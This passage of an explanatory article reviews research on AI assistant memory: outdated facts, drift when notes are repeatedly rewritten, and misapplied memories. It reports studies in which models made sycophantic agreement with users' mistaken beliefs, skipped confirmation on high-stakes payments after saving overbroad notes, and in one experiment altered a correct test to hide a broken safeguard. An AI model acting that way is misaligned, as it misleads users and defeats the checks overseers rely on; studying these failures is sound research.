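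The wording of the question strongly affected the ranking. For direct questions, which name the old fact ("does she still live in Seattle?"), LightMem ranked the old evidence first 88.2% of the time and the new evidence first 5.2%. For practical requests, which name neither the old fact nor the new one, the figures were 25.5% and 20.2%. A user who phrases a request in terms of her old circumstances is therefore more likely to get the outdated entry.

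In one scenario, a user who had been based in Seattle said she had settled into a place in Austin and was setting up utilities there. LightMem stored several entries about Austin but kept the one about Seattle. The model correctly answered that she had moved when asked directly whether she still lived in Seattle, but it began with Seattle advice when asked for neighbourhood resources there. In the search for that second request, the Seattle entry ranked first and the highest-ranked Austin entry was tenth.

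LightMem can give correct advice even when it still stores an outdated fact. One user used to see friends twice a week, then started a night-shift rotation that left her one free evening. When she asked whether she could commit to sessions every Tuesday and Thursday, the model warned her against it, even though the entry about her old routine ranked first and the one about her new schedule ranked fourth.

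The researchers saw a related pattern in two Qwen models that read the full history. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier piece of text as it processes the next. The models drew on both the old and new conversations while processing the question, but drew very little on the old conversation while processing the new one. This would fit a model that doesn't reconcile the two facts until it has to answer a question, though attention weights are only a loose guide to what determines an answer. CUPMEM, the researchers' fix, reconciles the facts when new information arrives.

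Other systems fail at different points. Murshed found that a later release of Mem0, version 2.0.11, no longer compares new facts with old ones to choose between adding and updating. Graphiti, which stores memories as a network of linked facts, marked old versions as invalid in 157 of 179 cases. But its default search did not use these marks, and a current version came first for only 34.7% of questions. When Murshed had the search put valid facts first, this rose to 83.3%. These tests used 150 facts.

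### When both versions reach the model

An outdated fact can do harm just by being in the context window alongside the current one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* with a list of 455 numbered statements, in which a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject. The list might name Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and later name Thomas Kyd, in which case the test counts Kyd as correct.

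The researchers asked the model 74 questions whose answers had changed, and gave it four statements with each. In one condition, these were the current statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones, so the amount of text stayed about the same. The instructions explained that higher-numbered statements were newer.

Without the outdated statement, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. With it, Qwen2.5-7B answered 33 correctly (44.6%) and the larger Qwen3-14B answered 65 (87.8%). In all 50 errors, the model gave the outdated value.

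Raising the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy on the full set of 100 questions from 45% to 32%, even though the search results always included the current statement. On a longer list of 2,310 statements, accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

The experiment shows that the outdated statement caused the errors, but not that the models preferred it because it was old. The models probably learned in training that Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. A model has no such prior knowledge of how a particular user gets to work, so the effect on personal memories could be smaller. Both models are also small by current standards and come from the same family.

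Murshed ran a similar comparison with real changes, using two variants of a memory system. One kept only the latest version of each fact, while the other kept every version. Both returned the same statement first for all 468 questions, but in the second variant, older versions filled the places below it. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly when the results contained no old versions and 32.7% when they did. For GLM-4.6, a model from another company, the figures were 97.9% and 68.4%.

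However, the statements had no visible dates, so a model could only guess which was current. When Murshed showed the year beside each statement, Qwen2.5-14B scored 98.3% with or without the old versions, and GLM-4.6 scored 95.7% with them and 97.2% without. For simple facts stated outright, these models' errors came mostly from the missing dates. Dates are less likely to help with the broken leg, because the model still has to realise that the injury affects the commute.

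An outdated note can do more harm with a wrong date than with no date. Hu and Ramachandran gave models a calendar entry with the correct meeting room and an old note with the wrong one. The largest model they tested, with 8 billion parameters, ignored the note when nothing made it look current. When the note looked newer than the calendar entry, the model followed it in up to 100% of cases. Memory software could accidentally cause the same error by rewriting an old entry and stamping it with the current date.

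*Fortunate Recall* (2026) offers a simple way to estimate what stale entries cost a system overall:

P(pass) = (1 − π) p<sub>0</sub> + π p<sub>1</sub>

Here π is the share of questions for which the search returns harmful outdated text, p<sub>0</sub> is the pass rate without such text (75.8% in the paper) and p<sub>1</sub> is the pass rate with it (6.0%). Mem0 returned harmful outdated text for 27% of questions, which gives an expected pass rate of about 57%. The paper's own system, FR-Graphiti, returned it for 8%, which gives about 70%. The predicted gap of 13 points is close to the 12 points observed. But the formula doesn't prove that outdated text caused the whole difference, because questions that bring up stale entries may be harder to begin with.

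According to *MemTrace* (2026), many wrong answers about long histories likewise come after the relevant evidence is already within the system's reach.

### How the problem grows over months

A person's tastes and circumstances change repeatedly, and old versions pile up in the agent's memory. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark that measures this effect using simulated conversations of ten people over a week, a month and a quarter. On average, a quarter contained 1,991 sessions and 1,171 operations on the person's information, 37% of them updates or deletions.

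The 600 questions ask a system to recall stored information, to reason over several pieces of it (is the user within her grocery budget?) or to recommend something that suits her current tastes. Each question comes with a list of things the answer should include and, where relevant, a list of outdated things it should leave out. Three models vote on whether the answer meets each item, and their verdicts agreed with human ones 88.3% of the time. The score is called Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy, or FAMA:

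FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA))

MPA is the share of required items that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated items that it avoids. The weight λ is the number of outdated items divided by the total number of items on both lists. Suppose a user has tired of Christopher Nolan's films and now prefers comedies. An answer that covers all three required items but also recommends a Nolan film, the one outdated item, has an MPA of 1, an FAA of 0 and a λ of 1/4. It scores 0.75, but would score 1 if only the required items counted.

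Six memory systems, all using GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, did worse as the history grew. On recall questions, A-Mem fell from 71.8 out of 100 after a week to 40.8 after a quarter, and Mem0 fell from 40.4 to 19.9. Outdated information caused a growing share of the loss. On average, the penalty for using it took away about 12% of the points the systems earned for required items after a week and 29% after a quarter.

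The penalty for using outdated information also changed which system looked best. After a month, MemoryOS and A-Mem scored higher than Nemori on required items alone, but Nemori relied less on outdated information and overtook both with the penalty applied.

Models that read the conversations directly, without a memory system, showed the opposite trend. Their penalty shrank over longer periods because much of the history no longer fitted in the context window. They used outdated facts less because they had access to fewer facts of any kind.

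Staleness matters much more for some tasks than for others. The researchers examined 75 wrong answers, 25 from the best-performing system on each of three tasks. Outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. In one case, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system suggested a historical biography. Incomplete retrieval caused 18 of the 25 recall errors and contributed to all 25 reasoning errors. Deleting old entries more aggressively might therefore improve a system's recommendations without helping it add up a month's spending.

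*EvalMem* (2026) compares seven memory systems, all of which scored lower on a benchmark with changing facts than on the recall benchmark LoCoMo, by 7.3 points on average. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, so the changing facts may not explain the whole drop.

Uddin and colleagues say real use is at least as hard as Memora, because real people give vaguer and more contradictory signals than simulated users. They may be right about how hard each change is to detect, but the simulated users also change unusually often. The quarterly figures come to about 22 sessions and nearly five updates or deletions a day. Someone who talks to an assistant twice a day would accumulate outdated entries far more slowly, but would also give it fewer chances to learn that something had changed.

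## How memory drifts when a model keeps rewriting it

Consolidation, or merging stored notes, is the usual cause of drift. In the physiotherapy example, a single merge turned a note about Tuesday mornings into "User prefers afternoon calls". A system that regularly consolidates its notes performs many such merges.

### What happens in a consolidation pass

Software may start rewriting stored memory after a session, on a schedule (ChatGPT's dreaming runs in the background) or when the store gets too large. It selects some entries, often similar ones, and gives them to a model with instructions to merge duplicates, settle contradictions and shorten the rest. The software replaces the old entries with the model's text, and the next rewrite starts from that text.

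If the original conversations aren't in the context window, the model can't distinguish what the user said from what an earlier pass introduced. Suppose the next pass finds "User prefers afternoon calls" beside "User moved a dentist appointment to 4 p.m." and writes "User is unavailable before noon." A later pass combines that with a note about emails she sent at midnight and writes "User works late and sleeps in." Each sentence is a fairly natural summary of its input, but the first merge dropped the word "Tuesday", which turned one morning a week into every morning. The later passes then added claims she never made, so a few weeks of physiotherapy led to an entry about her sleep.

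### How small losses add up

If each rewrite keeps a particular detail with probability r, the chance that the detail survives k rewrites is

P(detail survives) = r<sup>k</sup>

With r = 0.95, a single pass loses only about 5% of such details, but about half are gone after 14 passes. After 20, the chance of survival is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.36. A system that rewrote its store every night would reach 20 passes in under three weeks.

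The formula assumes that every pass is equally risky, that the passes are independent, and that a lost detail never comes back. Real details probably differ a good deal in how likely they are to survive a pass. If half of them have r = 0.99 and the other half r = 0.90, about 47% survive 20 passes, compared with 32% if all of them had the average rate of 0.945, because the details that remain after the early losses are mostly the ones that tend to last. A single pass can also remove most of a document at once.

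The formula also leaves out anything the model invents while rewriting, so a store could keep every detail the user gave and still be misleading.

### Why rewritten text moves towards what the model expects

Research on how languages change suggests where repeated rewriting leads. In iterated learning, each learner learns only from what the previous learner produced, as when children learn a language from parents who learned it the same way. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses this process mathematically. The learners start with a prior, a set of expectations about which languages are likely. Each learner hears some sentences, updates the prior by Bayes' rule, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces sentences in it for the next learner.

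After enough generations, the probability that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, regardless of which language started the chain. If learners always pick the most probable language, the prior still strongly influences the result, but the result also depends on how much information each learner passes on.

Their example with two languages carries over easily to a memory entry. Suppose an entry can read "User usually wants short answers" or "User wants short answers". Let a be the chance that a rewrite drops "usually" and b the chance that a rewrite adds it. In the long run, the probability that the entry contains "usually" is

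b / (a + b)

If a is 5% and b is 1%, that is one in six, whether or not the user ever said "usually". If b is zero, this becomes the survival formula with r = 1 − a, and "usually" eventually disappears permanently.

A chain of summaries passed between agents has the same structure. But the proof covers idealised learners who share one fixed prior, and a language model may not behave like them. A memory system also receives input from its user between passes, which can correct an entry that has drifted. The result gives a reason to expect that details to which a model assigns low probability will be lost, but it doesn't predict how fast.

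### Lessons that got worse with rewriting

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested repeated consolidation directly. Their agents stored lessons about how to do tasks such as shopping on a simulated website or finding and cleaning objects in a text-based house. The researchers often gave the agents correct solutions to learn from, so that bad source material couldn't explain a bad memory.

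The lessons typically became more useful at first, then less useful. On the shopping tasks, an agent scored 0.20 with no memory. With Agent Workflow Memory, a published method, it scored 0.64 using lessons drawn from 8 examples, but 0.20 again using lessons from 128.

The researchers also used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, in which a solver must work out from examples how one grid of coloured squares turns into another. They took 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory and had it write lessons from the correct solutions, one puzzle at a time, going through the set repeatedly. It then tried the same puzzles with only the lessons to help. Over ten runs, its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% with the lessons from the first round and 38.5% with those from the tenth. With the tenth-round lessons, it failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in every run.

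The 58.5% score without memory is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least half the time without memory, apparently in the same ten runs used for the score. This choice of puzzles can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, since the model had lessons both times.

A smaller experiment with 19 puzzles shows that stored lessons can make a model perform worse than it would without them. The puzzles came from six families, each with its own rule for choosing which shapes to change. After ten rounds, the memory contained a single entry, an instruction to find a large frame, delete everything outside it and hollow out the shapes inside. GPT-5.4 followed this instruction on a new puzzle that only required removing one colour, and failed on all ten test grids. Without the entry, it got all ten right.

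### One pass or many, and what goes into each

The model wrote better lessons from the same material when it consolidated everything in one pass than when it updated them incrementally. In the first run with the 19 puzzles, it still solved nearly all of them after a single pass but only 10 after incremental updates. Ten repeat runs gave a smaller gap, 70.0% against 55.8%. (According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of these problems, but in the body 54% is roughly the share it still solved.) On the household tasks, incremental updates lowered scores by 17 to 38 points.

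On the household tasks, lessons deteriorated faster when each update combined several kinds of task than when it dealt with one kind at a time. The models could tell the kinds apart. An agent free to keep original examples eventually built a clean set covering all six puzzle families, although that took 71 steps and 568 examples. When it had to consolidate at every step, it routinely merged lessons from different families.

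Stronger models didn't escape the decline. The researchers gave four of them full control over their own notes, with freedom to inspect, revise and delete, and tested them on 50 puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

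Two of the four models ended up worse than with no memory, one ended up the same, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain. Each puzzle is worth two points, so GPT-5.5's best score was only one puzzle above its starting point.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also report that seven published memory systems, including Mem0, declined in at least one setting. They measure decline as the best score minus the last one, which can never be negative and would show a decline even in scores that merely fluctuate. Many of the drops are too large to be explained by fluctuation alone, but the smaller ones are weak evidence of decline. Long inputs are an unlikely cause, since padding the prompt with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than four points.

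All of these lessons are about tasks. A capable model can often solve a puzzle without notes, so bad notes can be worse than none. But it can't work out a user's diet without being told, so a slightly garbled record of that preference may still be better than none. The way the text changes from one rewrite to the next is more likely to be similar for tasks and preferences.

### What the rewriting did to the text

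One entry dealt with puzzles that contain a large frame. GPT-5.4 first wrote instructions to delete the frame and everything outside it, keep the shapes inside, and in some cases flip them left to right. A later version replaced the flip with an instruction to recolour the shapes, and the last version replaced that with an instruction to move them a fixed distance. The main procedure stayed almost word for word the same, but the exception changed each time, probably to suit the latest puzzles. In a user profile, an "except when" clause at the end of an entry would be most at risk.

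Other entries became too general to use. GPT-5-mini rewrote its notes 50 times on a single puzzle that required recolouring the largest object. By the fiftieth version, "max size" had become the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so the solver could no longer work out from the notes what to measure.

Rewriting can also create unsupported rules. When the researchers included failed attempts in the material, hoping that GPT-5.4 would use them to prune bad entries, the model wrote a lesson about repairing letter-like shapes by shifting their strokes. None of the six puzzle families involves such repairs. The researchers traced the lesson to a code fragment that recurred in the failed attempts, a mistake the model had recorded as a technique.

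Repeated rewriting made a store of household lessons repetitive and less useful. GPT-5.4 wrote the ten original insights well, and GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, then rewrote the store 200 times. By the end, 21 of its 38 entries opened with advice to light objects with a desk lamp, which matters in only one task out of six, and two entries were identical. The store had also lost the useful tip that the agent can cool or clean an object without first putting it inside the fridge or the sink. The largest of three test models completed 41 of 48 tasks with the initial lessons, 22 with the final ones and 19 with no memory.

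When a model rewrites a memory entry, information attached to the old version can stay attached to the new one. In a memory system called ExpeL, entries collect votes as the model endorses or edits them. One entry began as specific advice about examining one object with the help of another and ended as a recommendation to prefer actions that advance the current subgoal. By then it had 99 votes, many of them for earlier versions. A date or a confidence score could mislead in the same way if software carried it over to a new wording.

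### When a long document collapses at once

Besides gradual erosion, rewriting can cause what *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls context collapse. The paper tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model keeps one document of strategies and rewrites all of it after each task. It used tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated email, file and other apps.

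After 60 steps the document had 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the document in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no document. This is a single case, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues observed something similar on the household tasks, where GPT-5-nano merged 50 entries into one in a single step. The largest test model went from 37 completed tasks to 24, still more than the 19 it completed without memory.

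A model that has to reproduce a whole document in order to change one line can lose any part of it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore divide the document into separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or harmed. Their method, ACE, splits the work into several steps:

1. A model attempts a task and marks which items were useful or misleading.
2. A second call to the model examines the attempt and extracts lessons from its successes and errors.
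3. A third call turns those lessons into a few new or changed items.
4. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, merges them into the document and leaves the other items alone.
5. From time to time, the software compares embeddings to find near-duplicates and removes them.

The researchers ran ACE on AppWorld with and without small, itemised edits. The average score was 53.3% with no document, 56.9% when the model rewrote the document in full, and 70.3% with itemised edits. Small edits are also cheaper. On a finance test, updating the document cost $2.90 with ACE and $17.70 with Dynamic Cheatsheet. However, the document gets longer, and on AppWorld it more than doubled the text the agent had to read per task, though providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

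Itemised edits protect existing entries from careless rewording, but they don't ensure that a new entry is correct. When ACE learned during the finance test without access to the right answers, its accuracy on one task fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. In the later comparison of seven systems, ACE had the largest drop, 50 points from its best score on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini. Incorrect entries are a particular concern in memories about people, because a user who gets a slightly unsuitable answer often doesn't mention it, whereas a program either runs or fails.

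### Which part of the update does the damage

To find out why incremental updates fail, Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do in each update. It learned from 400 puzzles, one at a time, and then attempted new puzzles from the same families:

| What the agent does with its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Has no memory | 38.6% |
| Rewrites existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only adds entries, and sees the earlier ones | 50.0% |
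| Adds and deletes entries but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds entries, and doesn't see the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original puzzles and solutions | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewriting in place the most damaging single step, but the table only partly supports that. Forbidding rewriting gained 6.8 points, about the normal variation between runs, while hiding the earlier entries gained another 20. Old mistakes evidently influenced how the model wrote new lessons even when it couldn't edit the old ones. When updates covered eight puzzles at a time, hiding the earlier entries no longer helped. Hiding them is also impractical, because a model that can't see what it has stored keeps storing it again. In that test, the store grew to nearly five times as many entries.

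An agent that could delete entries did better than one that could only add them, so shrinking a memory store does not necessarily harm it. Some loss remained under every restriction because even the first summary of a puzzle leaves something out.

### When consolidation is worth doing

Keeping everything has its own drawbacks. A store that only grows takes more work to search and read, and it fills up with duplicates. If a user mentions her diet in five conversations, five entries about it may push other relevant facts out of the search results. Outdated entries stay alongside current ones and can mislead the model. A year of someone's conversations is also much harder to fit in a context window than the original puzzles and solutions.

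Consolidation can also work well. On the household tasks, two small models completed 35 of 48 tasks, up from 15, using lessons that had been rewritten 20 times. ACE beat every version of the stored logs of past attempts in two of seven comparisons.

Memory that a model rewrites works better with fewer, larger updates. In the puzzle experiment, accuracy was 43.2% when updates were forced after every puzzle and 59.0% when they were forced after every 32. Handling one subject at a time also helps. Leaving the timing to the agent is less reliable than the paper's abstract suggests. Over ten runs, when updates came after every puzzle, agents that chose when to consolidate scored 6 points higher than agents that were forced to. When updates came after every eight puzzles, they scored 8 points lower.

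A simple precaution is to have the model treat its notes with suspicion. An automatic search for better instructions raised accuracy with a badly degraded memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The resulting instructions were to work from the examples first and ignore any stored strategy that conflicted with the model's own reasoning. An assistant can do this with a puzzle, but it has no independent way to check a stored user preference, such as a dislike of mornings.

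A model can check its summary against the original conversations if the system keeps them. When every pass starts from those conversations instead of the last summary, losses don't compound. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving any one pass (r = 0.95), it has a 95% chance of being in the store after the twentieth pass, compared with 36% in a chain of rewrites. If one pass drops the detail, the next can restore it. This method requires more reading on each pass, and it works only while the conversations still exist.

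## When a true memory is used in the wrong place

An accurate, up-to-date entry can still lead to a bad answer if the agent applies it to a request that has little to do with it. Brian Del Rosario, the software engineer whose chatbot kept raising his divorce, had been careful to keep it informed. The chatbot knew he had a wife and three children, so when the couple separated, he told it so that it would leave her out of a trip he was planning. After that, according to Hindustan Times, it blamed the divorce whenever he asked about his schedule or vented about work. He complained to the chatbot, but he says it "wouldn't let go of it."

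He had also mentioned that he was trying to lose weight, and the chatbot brought this up when he asked for restaurants on a trip where he didn't plan to diet.

It is hard to state a rule that would have prevented this. A divorce does affect someone's schedule, and Del Rosario likes it when the chatbot reminds him that he has a lot to deal with. But he objected to the chatbot bringing up the divorce at every opportunity.

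### Why one entry turns up everywhere

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many assistants put every stored entry in the context window for every request. The model may then receive an entry about a divorce along with a question about next week's calendar, and it has to work out whether they are connected.

Searching the store first leaves the model fewer entries to ignore, but a search prompted by a complaint about a stressful day may well return an entry about a stressful divorce. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy caused by memory, notes that a retrieved entry is usually relevant, but the model must still decide how to use it. The model might need to follow the entry as a preference, treat it as a mild constraint or disregard it. For example, a user's own taste is a poor guide to a decision she shares with other people.

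Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, define the problem in terms of scope. Let sc(H) be the situations in which a lesson from conversation H holds, and sc(m) the situations that the resulting note m covers as written. The note is too broad if it covers any situation that the conversation doesn't justify:

sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

Suppose a user says "no need to check with me" while an agent is deleting old files, and the agent saves the note "Do not ask for confirmation." An agent that follows this note exactly will skip confirmation in every later task. Mentioning the clean-up would correct the note, but the agent may still infer a general rule when reading it later.

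### How often models misuse what they know

*PersistBench*, released in February 2026, contains 500 test cases, each with a request and 4 to 16 memory entries about an invented user. In 200 cases, entries from one part of the user's life could leak into an answer about another. Another 200 test memory-induced sycophancy. In these, the request calls for an objective answer, but the entries contain a belief or self-image the model might support. The remaining 100 require a stored fact, so a model can't do well on the whole benchmark by ignoring memory.

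A judging model scored the replies. In the leakage and sycophancy cases, each tested model answered three times and failed if any reply clearly misused an entry. In the cases that required a stored fact, each tested model answered once and failed unless it fully used the relevant entries.

The test covered 18 models from ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage, 97.8% for sycophancy and 16.5% for useful memories. Some of the individual results:

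| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Useful memory not fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 83.5% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59% | 96% | 59% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 91% | 100% | 12% |

GPT-4o may have leaked little partly because it made little use of memory, since it fell short on more than half of the useful entries. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely leaked and almost never missed a useful entry, so a model can avoid leakage and still use memory well. Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect on leakage, reducing it in Kimi K2 and increasing it in Qwen3.

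The scoring makes failures look more frequent than a user would find them. If a model fails 53% of cases when one bad reply out of three is enough to fail a case, a single reply fails between 22% and 53% of the time. The lower figure applies if all cases are equally hard and the replies are independent, and the higher figure applies if a model that fails a case does so in all three replies. For sycophancy, the same calculation gives a single-reply failure rate of at least 72%.

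The cases are also unusually hard because a search program repeatedly rewrote them, favouring versions that made three target models fail. The researchers then checked the best candidates on other models. Human reviewers approved every case for realism, but nobody knows how often such cases come up in ordinary use. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

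When the researchers swapped memories between cases at random, leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Models therefore seem to leak an entry mostly when it has a superficial link to the request, such as a shared phrase or a broad theme. In other cases, the model attributed the user's traits to someone else in a similar position. The failure rate was highest, at about 61%, for entries about education in answers about health.

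### When a belief counts as evidence

The memory entry "User believes a loyal friend should lie to the police" may be accurate. It is no evidence that lying to the police is right, but a model can treat it as a reason to say so. TechCrunch's *How memory tools can make AI models worse* (June 2026) reported on two papers from the AI company Writer about this kind of error.

The findings on memory systems come from *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 598 existing questions, 398 on science and medicine and 200 on moral dilemmas with broad agreement about the right answer. For each question, a language model made up a misconception or a personal norm that would lead to the wrong answer. Two models then acted out a short conversation in which a user expressed that misconception or norm to an assistant.

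The tested model later had to answer the original question. It received no earlier conversation, the whole conversation, or only the entries that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. Sycophancy here means the share of questions the model had answered correctly without any conversation for which it now gave the user's wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
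|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversation | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Entries from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Entries from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Entries from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The figures in the top row are above zero because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. On the moral dilemmas, sycophancy at least tripled in all five tested models with one or more of the memory systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect on scientific questions was much smaller, so any claim that the models got worse applies mainly to moral judgment.

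On the paper's moral dilemmas, Mem0 had the highest rate of sycophancy, although it added an average of 47 tokens, the fewest of the three systems. Including the whole conversation gave the model far more of the user's words but did much less harm. These results don't fit TechCrunch's explanation that models grow more sycophantic as user input fills more of the context window.

A better explanation is that extraction keeps the user's claim and drops the assistant's objection. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user (43.7%) or pushed back (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user admitted the mistake after the assistant pushed back. With Zep, which retains some of what the assistant said, pushback alone lowered sycophancy from 24.8% to 15.7%. Presenting the original conversation as memories also raised sycophancy on moral questions to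 21.4%, compared with 12.6% when the same conversation came with a minimal prompt.

These conversations were invented, and each was about the question that followed. But *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci et al., 2025) found a similar effect using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Of the kinds of context tested, memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

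The other Writer paper appears to be *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026). It tested models on questions about company filings, adding made-up user preferences that pointed to a wrong answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87% to 49% when the preferences were in the prompt, and to 79% when they came from a memory tool. Neutral information lowered accuracy only to 83%. With the memory tool, 90% of GPT-5.2's wrong answers did not acknowledge the preference.

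### Requests that outgrow their occasion

Liang and colleagues tested what happens when an agent acts on its notes. Models carried out minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the model wrote a note. In a new session, the model read the note and was given a simulated high-stakes task, such as a large payment, where checking the details would reveal a reason to ask the user first.

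With a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without asking in 79% of everyday tasks and 81% of coding tasks, compared with under 1% of cases without one. The rate with notes was much lower for newer models, at about 16% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5% for Claude Fable 5, against about 1% without notes.

Fable 5 did less well with notes about feedback. Users complained that uncritical feedback had missed their mistakes, for example before a failed exam, and the models noted that these users wanted rigour. When the models later reviewed 40 sound arguments, Fable 5 claimed to find flaws in 54% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 in about 60%. Without notes, no model had exceeded 4%. Requests for kindness after a loss had the opposite effect. Asked to choose between two poems, Sonnet 4.6 picked the user's weaker one 55% of the time, up from 21%.

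The researchers counted only replies that asserted a flaw. A user who asks for rigour may well welcome more doubts about her work, but these replies would lead her to correct an argument that had nothing wrong with it.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to put fewer entries in the context window. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a search that returned only entries whose similarity to the request was above a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0 to 0.6, leakage fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But failures on useful memories rose from 20% to 97%, close to the rate with no memory at all.

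Having a second model choose the entries was less drastic. Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, failures on useful memories rose from 19% to 27%, and sycophancy hardly changed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what users ask. Suppose a share t of requests are likely to cause leakage and the rest need a stored fact. If both kinds of failure are equally bad, the filter reduces the total only when

19t > 8(1 − t)

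That requires t to be above about 30%. The real threshold is probably higher, because the leakage figures count a test as failed if any one of three replies fails. If users mostly want an assistant to use what they have told it, filtering could easily do more harm than good. In the finance study, filtering biased preferences out of the prompt raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 49% to 67%, still well below the original 87%.

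Telling the model to ignore irrelevant entries is easy, but the wording matters. On *PersistBench*, an instruction to disregard memories unless they were strictly necessary made the model ignore useful ones too. A prompt refined automatically from examples of failure struck a better balance. Under that prompt, the model had to separate directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant entries, and never treat the user's opinions as fact. Bensal and colleagues found that adding a warning about possible misconceptions in memories cut Mem0's sycophancy on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%, while accuracy on a recall test dropped by one point.

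Changing what the system stored worked better. Passing the assistant's replies to Mem0 along with the user's messages lowered the rate to 20.3%, and replacing the extracted entries with a summary of both sides of the conversation lowered it to 12.8%. Recall improved slightly in both cases. However, the first method often recorded the assistant's correction as part of the user's view, and the second had no way to update old summaries.

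Another option is to tag each entry with the situation it came from, such as "asked not to confirm file deletions during a clean-up". The evidence is mixed. Liang and colleagues found that notes that seemed fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of cases, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. A full transcript, which preserves the whole situation, often did much better than a note. In one experiment, models first repaired outdated software tests and later met a correct test that had caught a broken safeguard. Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test to hide the fault in 82% of cases when it had its own notes, 1% when it had transcripts and 3% when it had no memory. But for Opus 4.8, transcripts led to about as many unsafe actions on the high-stakes tasks as notes did. A short tag would probably help some models and not others.

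Separate memories for each project, which Claude already offers, keep an entry out of unrelated work however the model would interpret it. They would have prevented a note saved during a coding chore from affecting a payment at home, but not the next coding task, where it did just as much damage.

Separation also has a drawback when a request draws on several parts of someone's life. A family trip may depend on a child's allergy, a work deadline and a budget, each mentioned in a different conversation. Liu and colleagues built their benchmark partly to test how systems handle such requests, because testing recall of isolated preferences shows little about whether a system can combine them. Del Rosario now uses separate chatbots for separate parts of his life and an anonymous mode for anything sensitive. That should keep the divorce out of his work questions, but he has also said that a chatbot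 is sometimes the only one that gets the full picture of his mother's death, the divorce, the children and his job.

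## What an agent loses when it summarises its own work

An agent can also lose information during a single task, because a long task produces more text than the context window can hold. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a venue for a workshop, and the agent rules out the cheapest one because the lift is broken and one guest uses a wheelchair. When the window is nearly full, the software compacts the history into a summary. If the summary lists the venue as "ruled out" without the reason, the agent can't tell whether a discount should change the decision. If the summary omits the venue, the agent may find it again and book it.

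### The procedure

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sets out the full procedure. It defines a step as one response from the model together with the result of any tool it used. The figures below are illustrative and assume a window of 200,000 tokens with a trigger at 180,000.

1. The history grows with every step, since each web page, file and error message the agent reads stays in it.
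2. The software checks whether the remaining space has fallen below a threshold: C − |h<sub>t</sub>| < T<sub>comp</sub>. Here C is the size of the window, |h<sub>t</sub>| is the length of the history and T<sub>comp</sub> is 20,000 tokens, which leaves room to write the summary.
3. The software adds an instruction to the history, asking for the original goal, completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors and likely next steps. The model writes the summary S<sub>t</sub>.
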